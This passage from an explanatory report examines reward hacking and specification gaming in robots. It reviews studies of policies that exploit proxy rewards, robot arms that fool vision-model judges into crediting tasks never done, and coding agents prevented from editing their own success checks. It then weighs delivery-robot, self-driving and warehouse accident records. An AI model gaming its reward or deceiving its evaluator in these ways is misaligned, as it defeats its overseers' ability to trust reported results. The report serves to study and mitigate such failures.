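The sudden changes are more worrying for anyone who tests robots before release. An engineer who tried a small policy in the merging task would see it merge properly and would have no sign from its results that a larger one would block the ramp. "Larger" is relative to a very small network here, since the policy that Pan and colleagues used as their trusted example of proper merging had a single hidden layer of four artificial neurons.

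Capabilities other than policy size also mattered. In the traffic setting, cars that could control their acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In the Atari game, when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. That proxy had not caused a problem when only policy size varied. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their simulated recommendation system.

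Pan and colleagues tested whether three simple detectors could catch the change. Each detector compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and flagged large differences. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. On the average-speed task, the three scored 52.7%, 55.4% and 71.4%. The test used only 23 policies, seven of them bad, but it gives little reason to rely on detectors this simple.

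### Keeping a policy close to a trusted one

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same traffic simulator to examine why average speed had looked like a good proxy. They argue that designers choose a score that works for the range of behaviour they imagine as typical. When people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes, but this no longer holds once a policy behaves in ways that people don't.

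Their definition of reward hacking builds on this. It starts from a base policy, such as an imitation of human driving, and has two conditions:

- over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r;
- a policy trained on the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy.

The first condition excludes scores that were never reasonable. If someone rewarded a robot for the exact opposite of what they wanted, the outcome would be bad, but few people would call it reward hacking. The second condition sets a threshold, so a mediocre policy does not count. The definition by Skalse and colleagues has neither condition, so almost every proxy counts as hackable under it.

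The measured correlation between average speed and short commutes depends heavily on whose driving is used. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation when a human-like policy drove. Pan and colleagues had earlier found a negative one for the merging task, but they compared whole runs by policies that were still in training. In most of their other tasks the correlation was positive, and reward hacking occurred anyway. A delivery company could similarly find, from the records of careful human couriers, that deliveries taking fewer minutes were also the good ones, but it would learn little from this about a robot trained for speed over a million simulated trips.

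The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to train on the proxy but subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

J_proxy(policy) − λ × D(policy, base policy)

Here D measures how different the two policies are, and λ sets how much the difference matters.

There are two main ways to measure D. One compares the actions that the policies choose in a given situation, as is common in training language models. The other compares the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy ends up in each situation and what it does there. Suppose a delivery robot turns onto a dual carriageway and then drives normally. The first measure barely changes because the robot has taken only one unusual action, but the second changes a lot because the robot now spends its time somewhere the base policy never goes.

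Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared (χ²) divergence for the second measure. It rises steeply when a policy often does what the base policy rarely did. If the base policy spends a thousandth of its time in some situation and the new policy spends a tenth, that situation adds 0.1² / 0.001 = 10 to the χ² total. The more common KL divergence would add only about 0.46.

They prove that this kind of penalty puts a floor under the true reward. The inequality behind the result is

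gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Say r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by two standard deviations, which is possible only if χ² is at least 4. If χ² is 4, the inequality guarantees that the true reward rises by at least (2 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 1. If χ² is 16, the floor is (2 − 2.4) / 0.8 = −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. A weaker correlation leaves less room to depart from the base policy.

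A second neural network estimates the divergence during training. Laidlaw and colleagues tried the method on traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and language model training. Penalising differences in occupancy improved the true reward in all four. Penalising differences in actions was hard to tune in some of them, because it either failed to stop the hacking or prevented much improvement over the base policy.

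The method needs an acceptable base policy, and it can work badly if the best policy is very different from the base policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for such cases in four small grid-based games. For each game, they took a cautious policy, a policy that hacked the reward and a policy trained on the true reward, and checked whether any value of λ would make the policy trained on the true reward score highest.

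In a game called Rocks and Diamonds, a robot should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone, but pressing a switch makes rocks appear to be worth ten times as much as diamonds. No value of the penalty weight λ worked in any of ten training runs, because any penalty strong enough to rule out the switch also ruled out the best legitimate policy. In another game, a suitable λ existed in four to ten of the ten runs, depending on how the researchers set up the comparison. They compared finished policies and did not retrain any with the penalty, so the test shows that the penalty can fail but not how often it would fail on a robot.

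### Walking robots with faulty sensors

In the same study, Opryshko and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to rewarding a machine for moving dangerously fast. They used a standard simulated four-legged walker, which earns points for forward speed and loses some for hard contact. They added a sensor fault based on real legged robots, where a heavy landing can overload the accelerometer and make the robot seem faster than it is. Whenever the walker moved above a set speed and its contact force exceeded 400 units, it received a bonus of ten times that force.

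The bonus was therefore at least 4,000 points for a single step, while moving forward at the threshold speed earned only a few. The reward had mildly discouraged hard impacts, but it now strongly encouraged them when the robot was also moving fast.

With the bonus excluded from the score, a robot trained with a faulty sensor walked worse than one trained by the same standard learning algorithm with a working sensor. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that seeking hard landings made the gait unstable.

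They built similar faults into two other simulated robots. A running machine received a bonus for dipping its front end close to the ground at high speed, as if an optical speed sensor had come too near the surface. A robot arm received 50 points for holding its tip in one small region for 15 steps, as if it were pressing a hidden button. The arm was very unlikely to find the button by moving at random, but if its assigned target lay in that region during even one practice round, it learned to press the button.

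All of these faults were planted, so the experiments show that a learner will exploit a flaw of this size once it comes across it, but not how often engineers leave such flaws in real rewards. Contact force is only a rough stand-in for injury, because the walker was alone in its simulator and a hard footfall differs from a blow to a person.

The purpose of the study was to test a filter that decides which experiences a robot may learn from. When an experience brings a reward that differs noticeably from what the robot's own model predicts, the filter does the following:

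1. It makes two copies of the robot's policy and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs both copies and scores them with the robot's current estimate of what is valuable.
3. It discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

Training with the filter worked about as well as training on the true reward in all three robot tasks and all four grid games, but training the three robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The researchers also tried a faster method, in which they froze the robot's model of the reward before the robot discovered the fault and trained on the frozen model. It did equally well on average in all three robot tasks, but failed badly in one grid game, where the frozen model was wrong about the true reward.

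Neither method would help much with a delivery robot scored on time, because both rely on the fault being absent from the robot's early experience. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their filter will let a harmful policy through if the reward model has already learned to reward it. A robot that crosses on red to save 40 seconds receives exactly the reward expected for saving 40 seconds, so nothing about the reward would look unusual and the filter would not run its check.

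### Rewards written by a language model

Some engineers now ask a language model to write the reward function. In a student course project, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote rewards for a simulated robot arm. Coursework done entirely in simulation is weaker evidence than the studies above, but this project measured success and rough movement separately.

One task was to pick up an object and place it at a target. GPT-4o's first formula gave 1 point for each step in which the object was within 5 centimetres of the target, and otherwise subtracted the distance between them. The formula favours speed even though it has no term for time, because the arm loses points on every step until the object is within that range.

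The students had GPT-4o revise its formulas using the training results, then tried several additions. One penalised the arm for straying from a reference policy trained only on whether the arm completed the task. Another, a physics penalty, subtracted points for large commands, abrupt changes and signs of rough handling such as drops. In the table, a "jerk violation" is a change between consecutive commands that exceeds a fixed limit.

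| Reward | Pick and place: success | Pick and place: jerk violations | Sliding an object: success | Sliding an object: jerk violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised formula | 52% | 24.4% | 64% | 14.3% |
| With penalty for straying | 93% | 57.5% | 58% | 9.9% |
| With physics penalty | 3% | 0.1% | 62% | 4.8% |

In the pick-and-place task, the version of the arm that succeeded most often was also the roughest, so a team comparing versions by success rate alone would have chosen it. The penalty for straying from the reference policy is related to the one that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, and the result points to a weakness of the whole approach. Nothing encouraged the reference policy to move gently, so keeping the arm close to it did not encourage gentle movement either.

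For sliding, the physics penalty cut jerk violations by two-thirds with almost no loss of success. In pick-and-place, it nearly stopped the arm from completing the task. Jerk almost disappeared, but oversized commands rose from 15.5% to 59.2%, so the penalty did not make the arm safe in every respect. At ten times the strength, it also reduced success at sliding to zero.

Whether the rough arm was gaming its specification depends on what the designers wanted. The students imagined the object as fragile, but nothing in the simulator could break. They also based their measure on the commands sent to the arm and did not report how hard it pressed on anything.

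### Physical robots

Specification gaming also occurs on real machines, although the clearest small example was harmless. A hobbyist built a wheeled robot that taught itself to drive around his flat using a camera. It received a penalty whenever an accelerometer detected a collision, and no other reward or penalty, so the best possible score was zero. It first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could do indefinitely without hitting anything.

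The robot's builder recognised that it had met its objective perfectly. He added a penalty that grew the longer the robot went without driving straight, and limited how sharply it could change its steering. The robot then learned to avoid some of the obstacles in the flat, but not ones it hadn't seen before. It controlled only its steering and drove at a fixed speed of about 40 centimetres per second, so it could not have learned to drive faster. The loophole came from a score that counted only safety and not whether the robot got anywhere, which is the reverse of the delivery robot's problem.

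Larger laboratories have faced a different difficulty because a robot's reward may depend on a camera and a program that interprets its images. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms from scratch, with rewards coming only from an AI model that watched the video. At each step, the reward was the model's estimate of how far the task had progressed. They compared a model built for this purpose, also called SOLE-R1, with general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, both of which now have successors.

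SOLE-R1 was tested on 40 tasks, six of them on a real arm, such as picking up a can, opening a drawer and inserting a pipe. Arms trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least 50% of the time on 24 tasks. Arms trained with GPT-5 did so on seven, and arms trained with Gemini on five.

The general-purpose models failed mostly because the arm had learned to exploit their errors. They mistook an object hidden from view for one the arm had lifted, or a gripper close to an object for one holding it. Over many attempts, the arms learned to position objects or the camera to produce these errors, and collected high rewards for tasks they hadn't done. DeepMind's simulated hand had fooled a human judge in much the same way. SOLE-R1 failed more often by giving too little reward for an arm to learn from.

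Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 recorded attempts by hand, some simulated and some real, to see what the models were getting wrong. Imagined success accounted for 42% of the failures with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini 3 Pro and 9% with SOLE-R1. Each percentage is based on a small number of cases because the 100 attempts cover all the methods. Each real-arm task also had only one training run.

SOLE-R1's most common error, which is more relevant to physical harm, was missing a brief event such as the first moment of contact or the release of a latch. It did this in 34% of its failures, most often when the change was hard to see, the gripper was in the way or the event fell between two of the model's checks. A robot that clips somebody's ankle, or an instrument that nicks a blood vessel, also makes brief contact that a camera can easily miss. A designer who penalized such contact would need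 a more reliable way to detect it.

Schroeder and colleagues also found that robot arms could exploit SOLE-R1 more easily when genuine failed attempts were removed from its training videos. The model had been trained on too few examples of failure, so it gave credit for merely being close to the goal. They warn that even the full version is no substitute for a robot's safety mechanisms.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems even more of the work. Coding agents, language models that write and run programs, built the reward functions for real two-armed robots and then improved the robots' policies. The tasks included putting pins into 4-millimetre-wide holes and cutting the end off a zip tie.

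The set-up included several protections against false rewards. The program had to check two camera views to decide whether a strap had gone through the head of a zip tie, because a failure could look like a success from a single view. For the pins, the agents combined the camera image with the depth of insertion and an estimate of force, so an arm would have to produce several misleading readings at once to earn a false reward. People supplied a few minutes of labelled successes and failures to test the zip-tie check, and the agents could not train on these examples or change how the accuracy score was calculated.

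Once the reward was finished, the agents could no longer edit it, so they could not raise their scores by making the success check easier to pass while improving the policy.

Xiao and colleagues also limited where the arms could go and how they could move. Breaking a limit ended the attempt and counted as a failure, so an arm could not improve its success rate by leaving the safe region. But each attempt allowed up to eight retries, and a pin inserted on the last retry counted the same as one inserted on the first, whatever the earlier tries had done to the pin.

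The project also compared a simulator with a real robot on one task, pushing a T-shaped block into position. All three coding agents solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real arm, where friction and the block's movement varied between attempts. A shortcut that works in simulation could fail on a real robot for the same reason. A real robot could also find shortcuts that the simulator doesn't allow.

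## Accident records of delivery robots, self-driving cars and warehouses

Several people have reported injuries from delivery robots, but nobody has shown that any of the accidents below happened because a robot learned to save time. Outsiders rarely know what score the software was built or trained to raise. The records on self-driving cars and warehouses give more information about causes, and in those cases people, rather than a learning algorithm, accepted extra risk in return for speed or a smoother ride.

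### Tallinn, October 2026

The accident that most resembles the red-light example happened in Tallinn, Estonia, at about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026. A Starship robot working for the delivery company Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing as a city bus approached. The driver braked sharply, and several standing passengers fell. The bus hit the robot and pushed it along the road.

The bus operator, Tallinn Transport (TLT), gave the first account. According to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, TLT said that the robot had crossed on red and that the bus driver and other road users confirmed this. It said "up to nine" passengers were injured. Andrei Novikov, a TLT board member, blamed the robot but said that the police had to establish the circumstances.

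The injuries seem to have been fairly minor. In ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, Novikov said the driver asked whether anyone needed help, and no passenger wanted an ambulance. The driver and TLT's control centre then agreed that the bus should continue its route. One passenger later complained to TLT about their health. Novikov thought a more sudden stop would have had much worse consequences.

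Starship blamed a misread signal, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. Its head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system. From the robot's position, the pedestrian signal also lined up with the vehicle signal, making them harder to tell apart. He added that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly.

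It is unclear whether he meant a broken part. Xataka's Spanish report, *Un robot de reparto provoca un accidente con nueve heridos en Tallin*, describes the fault as sensitivity to light, which could also mean that a working camera coped badly with glare. That would be a wider problem than a broken sensor, because every robot in the fleet could make the same error near a lit billboard. Either fault would be a failure of perception, not specification gaming.

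Aaviksoo also said that the absence of approaching vehicles may have influenced the robot's decision to cross, which fits less neatly with an error of perception. The software may have used the empty road as evidence that the light was green because it could not identify the signal's colour with confidence, which would still be an error of perception. Or it may weigh a clear road against a red light and cross when the risk looks low enough, which is the trade-off in the red-light calculation.

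Starship's explanation, given by Aaviksoo, was that the robot had misread the signal, which supports the first possibility. Starship could check this with the simulator test described earlier, but outsiders would need the robot's logs and software to run it.

A misread signal also doesn't fully explain why the robot failed to stop for the bus. Maria Pashkevich, who heads road safety at Estonia's Transport Administration, says a robot must make sure it is safe to cross, give way where the rules require it and not endanger other road users. The robot may have detected the bus too late or not at all, or it may have predicted that the bus would stop.

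In 2017, a car and a Starship robot collided on a Tallinn crossing where the robot had a green light. In Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus*, Starship's Allan Martinson said that the robot had detected the car but drove on because it had right of way. Starship had taught it not to cross without right of way. The robot got a few scratches, and nobody was hurt.

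Driving on whenever the robot has priority is faster than waiting until a driver has visibly stopped. But the robot in 2017 was following its designers' rule, so the case does not meet the test's requirement of a conflict with their intentions. Starship may have changed that rule in the nine years since. If it still uses a similar one, a robot that mistook red for green could detect an approaching bus and still drive out.

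In another collision, in April 2020, a bus driver told Rus.Postimees (*Невозможное возможно?*) that a robot had waited on the pavement while he turned right, then set off and hit the bus when about a third of it had passed the corner. The collision left only scratches. The article also says that drivers had little reason to give way to these robots, which took a long time to detect that a car had stopped. Such caution slows deliveries, so a company trying to speed them up would have a reason to reduce it. There is no evidence here that Starship did so.

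### Did the Tallinn robot flee?

Tallinn Transport said that the robot left before the police arrived. Aaviksoo replied that the robot had contacted Starship's support team, whose job was to move it out of the road, and had then waited by the kerb for about ten minutes. Both accounts could be true. If a person moved the robot, its departure from the crossing is not evidence of what its software had learned.

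Aaviksoo's defence shows how an operator can miss an injury. He said the situation had seemed clear because the bus had driven away and Starship had detected no police or rescue vehicles. Estonian rules require a robot's operator to notify the emergency services if someone is hurt and the operator can recognise this, for example through a camera. But the passengers who fell were inside the bus, where a camera on the robot might well not show them falling.

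The robot's collision with the bus would be easy to count, unlike the near miss in the earlier hypothetical, so a penalty for collisions would apply. But the penalty would be the same whether the bus was empty or full of standing passengers. To make it reflect the harm, Starship would need information from the bus company or the passengers, which might arrive days later.

Starship also defended its record at the junction. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026), a German report from the news agency dpa, Aaviksoo said that the company's robots had already passed through it successfully more than 4,000 times. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the risk of an accident were 1 in 4,000 per crossing, the chance of completing 4,000 crossings without one would be

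(1 − 1/4,000)^4,000 ≈ 37%

so a clean record of that length would not be surprising. A risk of 1 in 4,000 would be far too high for a fleet that makes 125,000 crossings a day, since it would mean about 31 accidents daily.

The total also mixes easy crossings with difficult ones. Thousands of daylight crossings provide little information about crossing on a dark evening with a lit billboard behind the signal. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents.

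The register's entry is based on press reports up to 8 November 2026 and links no document from a regulator or court. The evidence that the robot crossed on red is fairly good. Crossing without waiting would normally save time, and Starship evidently did not want the robot to do it. But we cannot call the accident specification gaming without knowing whether the robot's objective included time, and a misread signal is the better-supported explanation.

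### A cyclist in Jersey City

A cyclist in Jersey City, New Jersey, reported more serious injuries from a collision at about 5 p.m. on 22 October 2025. The 32-year-old man was on his way home from work and says that an Uber Eats robot suddenly cut in front of him. He went over the handlebars and landed on his head and shoulder. This account comes from 이 (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun* that relays American news reports.

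The cyclist reports a concussion and a broken collarbone, and says he briefly lost consciousness and still needs physiotherapy. A witness parking nearby described seeing him and his bicycle in the air. His lawyer believes this is the first reported injury from a delivery robot in New Jersey. The cyclist plans to sue Avride, the robot's manufacturer, and these claims come from one side of the dispute.

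Avride said it knew of the accident but could not discuss it in detail because of the legal proceedings. It added that its vehicles are programmed to follow traffic laws and safety rules strictly. On its website, the company had made the much stronger claim that ultrasonic sensors stop the robot when something unexpected appears and that the robot never collides with people or obstacles.

After the collision, the robot reportedly tried to continue its delivery, and bystanders blocked it with their legs. A navigation program keeps heading for its destination unless something triggers a stop, so the robot may have set off again because it did not recognise the collision or had no rule for what to do after one. This explanation is simpler than the robot prioritising its delivery over an injured man, and it would apply even if nobody had ever scored the robot on speed.

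The robot's attempt to leave may still reflect a poor objective. If its software counts completed deliveries and ignores any harm the robot causes, staying with an injured cyclist adds nothing to its score. Avride would need to disclose how the software detected collisions and whether stopping reduced the score before anyone could confirm this. It is also unclear why the robot cut in front of the bicycle. Doing so could have saved a second or two, but the robot could also have failed to see the cyclist or misjudged his speed.

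The robot was probably not moving fast, since the model has a top speed of 8 kilometres per hour. Much of the danger came from the cyclist's speed and the height of his fall. A low top speed therefore gives limited protection to people who fall because a robot is in their way.

### A parking attendant in Arizona

In an Arizona case, the main uncertainty is whether the robot was driving itself. Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, is suing Starship over an accident on 22 September 2023, when she was 73. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* summarises her complaint from court records. She says a robot crossed in front of her, then suddenly reversed into her lower leg and knocked her down as she tried to walk behind it.

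The complaint alleges that the software and sensors were defective, but also that an unidentified remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot backward into her. If the operator steered it, no learned shortcut was involved. If the software reversed the robot, it might have been correcting its route or making room for something, and it might not have checked properly behind the robot.

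According to the police report described in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), the robot drove away after Perez fell and then reversed a second time. The lawsuit's account leaves this out. The software may have been stuck between two plans, or a remote operator may have been trying to reposition the robot. Starship gave the police video from the robot, which could help determine the cause.

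The sources also differ on the injuries. The officer recorded a cut on Perez's arm, but according to the lawsuit, doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture. An officer at the scene could easily have missed a fracture, so both accounts could be true. In a database based only on the first police report, the accident would appear far less serious than it does in the lawsuit.

Arizona requires companies that operate delivery robots to have a person actively monitoring the robots and able to take control. After the Tallinn accident, Aaviksoo said that Starship's robots were not under constant observation, and that watching several thousand of them around the world would be "not physically possible or economically sustainable". His remark shows that the amount of human supervision is partly a business decision, although it doesn't establish how Starship supervised its robots in Arizona three years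 earlier. A company that wanted more deliveries per employee would have a reason to reduce supervision.

### Two bus shelters in Chicago

Two delivery robots broke glass panels in Chicago bus shelters in March 2026. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports that a Serve robot hit the first shelter on a Sunday and a Coco robot hit the second on the following Tuesday. Both companies said nobody was hurt.

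Failure to detect the glass would explain these crashes more simply than pressure to be fast. Cameras and laser scanners have difficulty with transparent surfaces and may register what lies behind the glass instead. Driving into a glass panel ends or delays a delivery, so the crash itself would lower a score based on time, though such a score could still have encouraged the robots to approach too fast or pass too close.

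Coco opened an internal investigation and said its robots had a top speed of about 5 miles per hour. It said the crash was its robots' first collision "with a structure like this" in more than a million miles of deliveries. That excludes collisions with people, cars and bicycles, and perhaps with lamp posts, so the statement doesn't give Coco's overall collision rate.

The crashes happened during a city pilot programme meant, according to Chicago's mayor, to evaluate the robots' performance and find areas for improvement. A record of how often robots nearly hit people is much more useful for that purpose than a count of broken shelters.

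### What operators count

The figures operators cite publicly mostly measure how much work their robots have done. They can help put an accident in proportion, but each leaves out information that an accident investigator would want.

| Operator's figure | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Starship: 11 million deliveries over 24 million km | Collisions, injuries and near misses over that distance |
| Starship: more than 4,000 successful passes through the Tallinn junction | How many were in the dark, and how many were on red |
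| Coco: one crash into a bus shelter or similar structure in over a million miles | Collisions with everything else |

In their statements about these accidents, the companies did not say whether any of the figures affects how they train or tune their robots. Completed deliveries would be an obvious measure for choosing between two versions of the software, but a company can also publish such figures for investors and customers without using them in training.

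The accident record is evidence against the most extreme version of the problem. If Starship's robots crossed on red whenever the risk was just under 1 in 250, as the invented reward would encourage, even a small share of their daily crossings would produce many collisions, and somebody would notice. Either Starship's objective is much more cautious or other safeguards prevent most of the dangerous crossings. A subtler shortcut, such as passing pedestrians a little too closely, could go unnoticed for much longer.

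Accident rates are also easy to get wrong. Starship's public figures do not include a count of injuries, so the following rates are only illustrations. If the accidents in Tallinn and Arizona were the only two in which its robots had injured anyone, the rate over 24 million kilometres would be one injury accident per 12 million kilometres. If there were ten more that never reached the news, it would be one per 2 million. In 2017 Martinson told Delfi that the company had no worldwide catalogue of its robots' collisions with cars, although it had just passed a million road crossings.

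Official databases may be incomplete. After the Tallinn accident, Pashkevich said that Estonia's accident information system contained no casualty accidents involving delivery robots, but that some might have happened without anyone reporting them to the police.

Insurance records could list an injury caused by a delivery robot under another vehicle. Lauri Potsepp of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau told ERR News that a passenger who falls when a bus brakes can claim from the bus's insurer, whoever caused the accident. If a delivery robot caused it, that insurer may later recover the money from the robot's owner. A search only for claims against delivery robots could miss the passenger's original claim.

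Near misses are even harder to count. A pedestrian who jumps out of a robot's way has little reason to call the police, and the robot has no collision to record. But near misses are probably the best early evidence of an unsafe shortcut, because they happen more often than injuries. A company could look for them by recording how closely and how fast its robots pass people.

Even a complete list of accidents wouldn't establish why they happened. For a crossing like the one in Tallinn, an investigator would need to see:

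- what colour the software thought the signal was, and how confident it was;
- which vehicles it had detected, and where it expected them to go;
- how it scored waiting compared with crossing;
- whether a late delivery changed those scores;
- whether a person was controlling the robot.

A robot's scoring matters because better signal recognition would stop it from crossing on red if it had mistaken red for green, but not if it was crossing to save time.

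### A rolling stop and a delayed brake

American safety agencies have obtained this kind of detail about self-driving cars. Two of their best-known cases involve a preference for speed or smoothness that came from people.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled its "Full Self-Driving" beta software because a feature called "rolling stop" let vehicles pass through junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping completely. Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration covers 53,822 vehicles.

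The feature worked only when the car detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was good enough, and every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update and said it knew of no crashes or injuries from it.

The feature resembles a robot that crosses on red when the road looks clear. It skips a legally required full stop to save a few seconds and relies on the car's sensors to do so safely. If a parked van hides a child from the cameras, the car may wrongly detect that the conditions for a rolling stop are met. Tesla's engineers built the feature deliberately, and the cars used it as intended. The recall is therefore evidence that a company will accept an unsafe shortcut by design, not that software discovered one.

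An Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, published in 2019, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.

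Two design choices then limited the braking. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber's software also held back hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, a feature called action suppression. The delay gave the software time to check whether the danger was real, or the human safety driver time to take over. Uber wanted to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently.

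The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the delay used up nearly all of the remaining time. At the impact speed of 39 miles per hour, a car covers about 17 metres in a second. When the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car only gradually, because Uber had designed it not to brake at full force when it calculated that this could no longer prevent a collision.

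A smooth ride is a reasonable goal, since needless hard braking can injure passengers and cause rear-end collisions. Uber's mistake was to pursue it without a reliable backup. It relied on the safety driver, and the board found that she had been looking at her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

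Uber's engineers chose the braking delay, so it was not specification gaming by a learned policy. But it does show how a goal that people can easily notice, such as a smooth ride, can take priority over one that matters only in rare emergencies. Uber's testers would have felt the car brake at every false alarm, but could have driven for months without meeting a situation in which a one-second delay was fatal.

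Video of the Uber crash could show that the car failed to brake, but investigators needed the software's records and Uber's explanation of its settings to learn why. Similar records from the Tallinn robot would probably show whether it misread the signal.

### Robots that raise the pace for people

In a warehouse, a throughput target can cause injuries without a robot touching anyone. Many large warehouses use mobile robots that bring shelves of goods to a worker, who stands in one place and picks out the items. The worker walks much less but also loses the pauses between picks. If managers raise the target to match what the robots can deliver, the worker has to repeat the same movements much faster.

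A faster pace can raise the number of injuries per hour even when each pick becomes safer. Suppose a worker in a conventional warehouse picks 100 items an hour and suffers a strain once in every 100,000 picks, or once every 1,000 hours. Robots then raise the pace to 300 items an hour and halve the risk of each pick by removing some awkward lifting. The worker now suffers a strain once in every 200,000 picks, or about once every 667 hours.

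If the warehouse's managers count injuries per item, they see the rate fall by half, even though each worker gets hurt 50% more often. The robots could perform exactly as designed throughout, and an engineer who tested them only for collisions would find nothing wrong.

In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a study of injury records from Amazon's warehouses, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran found that robotic sites had about 40% fewer severe injuries than conventional ones but about 77% more of the less severe kind. This pattern would make sense if robots take over some of the most dangerous tasks but make the remaining work faster and more repetitive.

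An earlier analysis, published in 2020 by the American news organisation Reveal, used Amazon's internal records for 2016 to 2019. It reported that serious injuries were about 50% more common at warehouses with robots than at those without. The two results may differ partly because the analyses classify injuries differently. A simple comparison also can't separate the effect of robots from other differences between the sites, such as age, size and the goods they handle. I would put more weight on the academic study, but neither is a randomised experiment.

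The link between injuries and speed targets is more direct in *The Injury-Productivity Trade-off*, a report that the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee published in December 2024 under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. It found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also described Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that linked injuries to the pace of work and recommended changes the company did not adopt.

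Amazon rejected the report's conclusions, saying that the committee had relied on outdated documents and that a later internal review had found Project Soteria's analysis wrong. The committee's staff were also making a political case against the company, so their selection of documents deserves some caution. Still, an internal study that links pace with injury is more relevant evidence than a comparison of injury rates alone, because it examines the pace target itself.

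Warehouses come closer to passing the first part of the test than the delivery accidents do, because managers know how many items each worker handles and can set targets for that number. But the people setting the pace are doing the optimising. If workers skip safe lifting techniques to meet a target, they are taking an unsafe shortcut, much like a robot that crosses on red. Unlike the robot, the workers know about the danger and suffer the injuries themselves.

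## Surgical robots and procedure time

In most robotic operations, the surgeon sets the pace, so any injury caused by rushing comes from the surgeon's haste. The surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles, and the robot's arms copy those movements inside the patient. The best-known robot of this type is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) reports that almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, and that a surgeon controls every movement.

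### Who controls the instruments

A robot can take its own shortcuts only if it chooses some of its movements, and few approved surgical robots do. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. According to a summary of that review in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026), 86% of the 49 robots only assisted a surgeon who stayed in control. Three had "conditional autonomy", meaning the robot plans how to do a task and a person approves the plan. One takes prostate biopsies, one mills bone and one transplants hair.

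Another cleared machine, AquaBeam, removes prostate tissue by itself, so autonomous surgery on soft tissue exists outside the laboratory. But it performs one narrow procedure, following a plan the surgeon has defined.

Researchers disagree about how to rate the autonomy of surgical robots. *Surgery 4.0* puts surgeon-driven robots at level 1 of the six-level autonomy scale, while others put them at level 0. It also places robotic bone milling at level 4, one step below full autonomy, although the bone-milling robot in the FDA review is at level 3. For specification gaming, the label matters less than how much the robot decides once the operation has begun. Bone and a docked eye hardly move, so a surgeon can set the plan in advance and leave the robot little room to find a shortcut. Bowel and liver stretch, shift with each breath and bleed, so a robot working on them has to keep making decisions.

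*Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals in September 2026. Shahid and colleagues found no report of a robot using reinforcement learning to operate autonomously on a living person. A surgeon remotely controlled even the humanoid robots that recently removed gallbladders from live animals (New Atlas, *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery*). The danger to patients from a surgical robot that learns to operate too quickly is therefore still hypothetical.

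### Why minutes are a tempting score

*Understanding Costs of Care in the Operating Room* (Childers and Maggard-Gibbons, 2018) puts the cost of operating theatre time in Californian hospitals at about $37 a minute. At that rate, a robot that saved 20 minutes per operation would save about $740 each time.

Complications are also more common in longer operations. *Prolonged Operative Duration Is Associated with Complications* (Cheng, Clymer and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 66 studies. The likelihood of complications rose by 14% for every extra 30 minutes, and roughly doubled in operations that exceeded thresholds of two hours or more. Some of the researchers worked for Ethicon, which sells surgical instruments, but many independent studies have found the same pattern.

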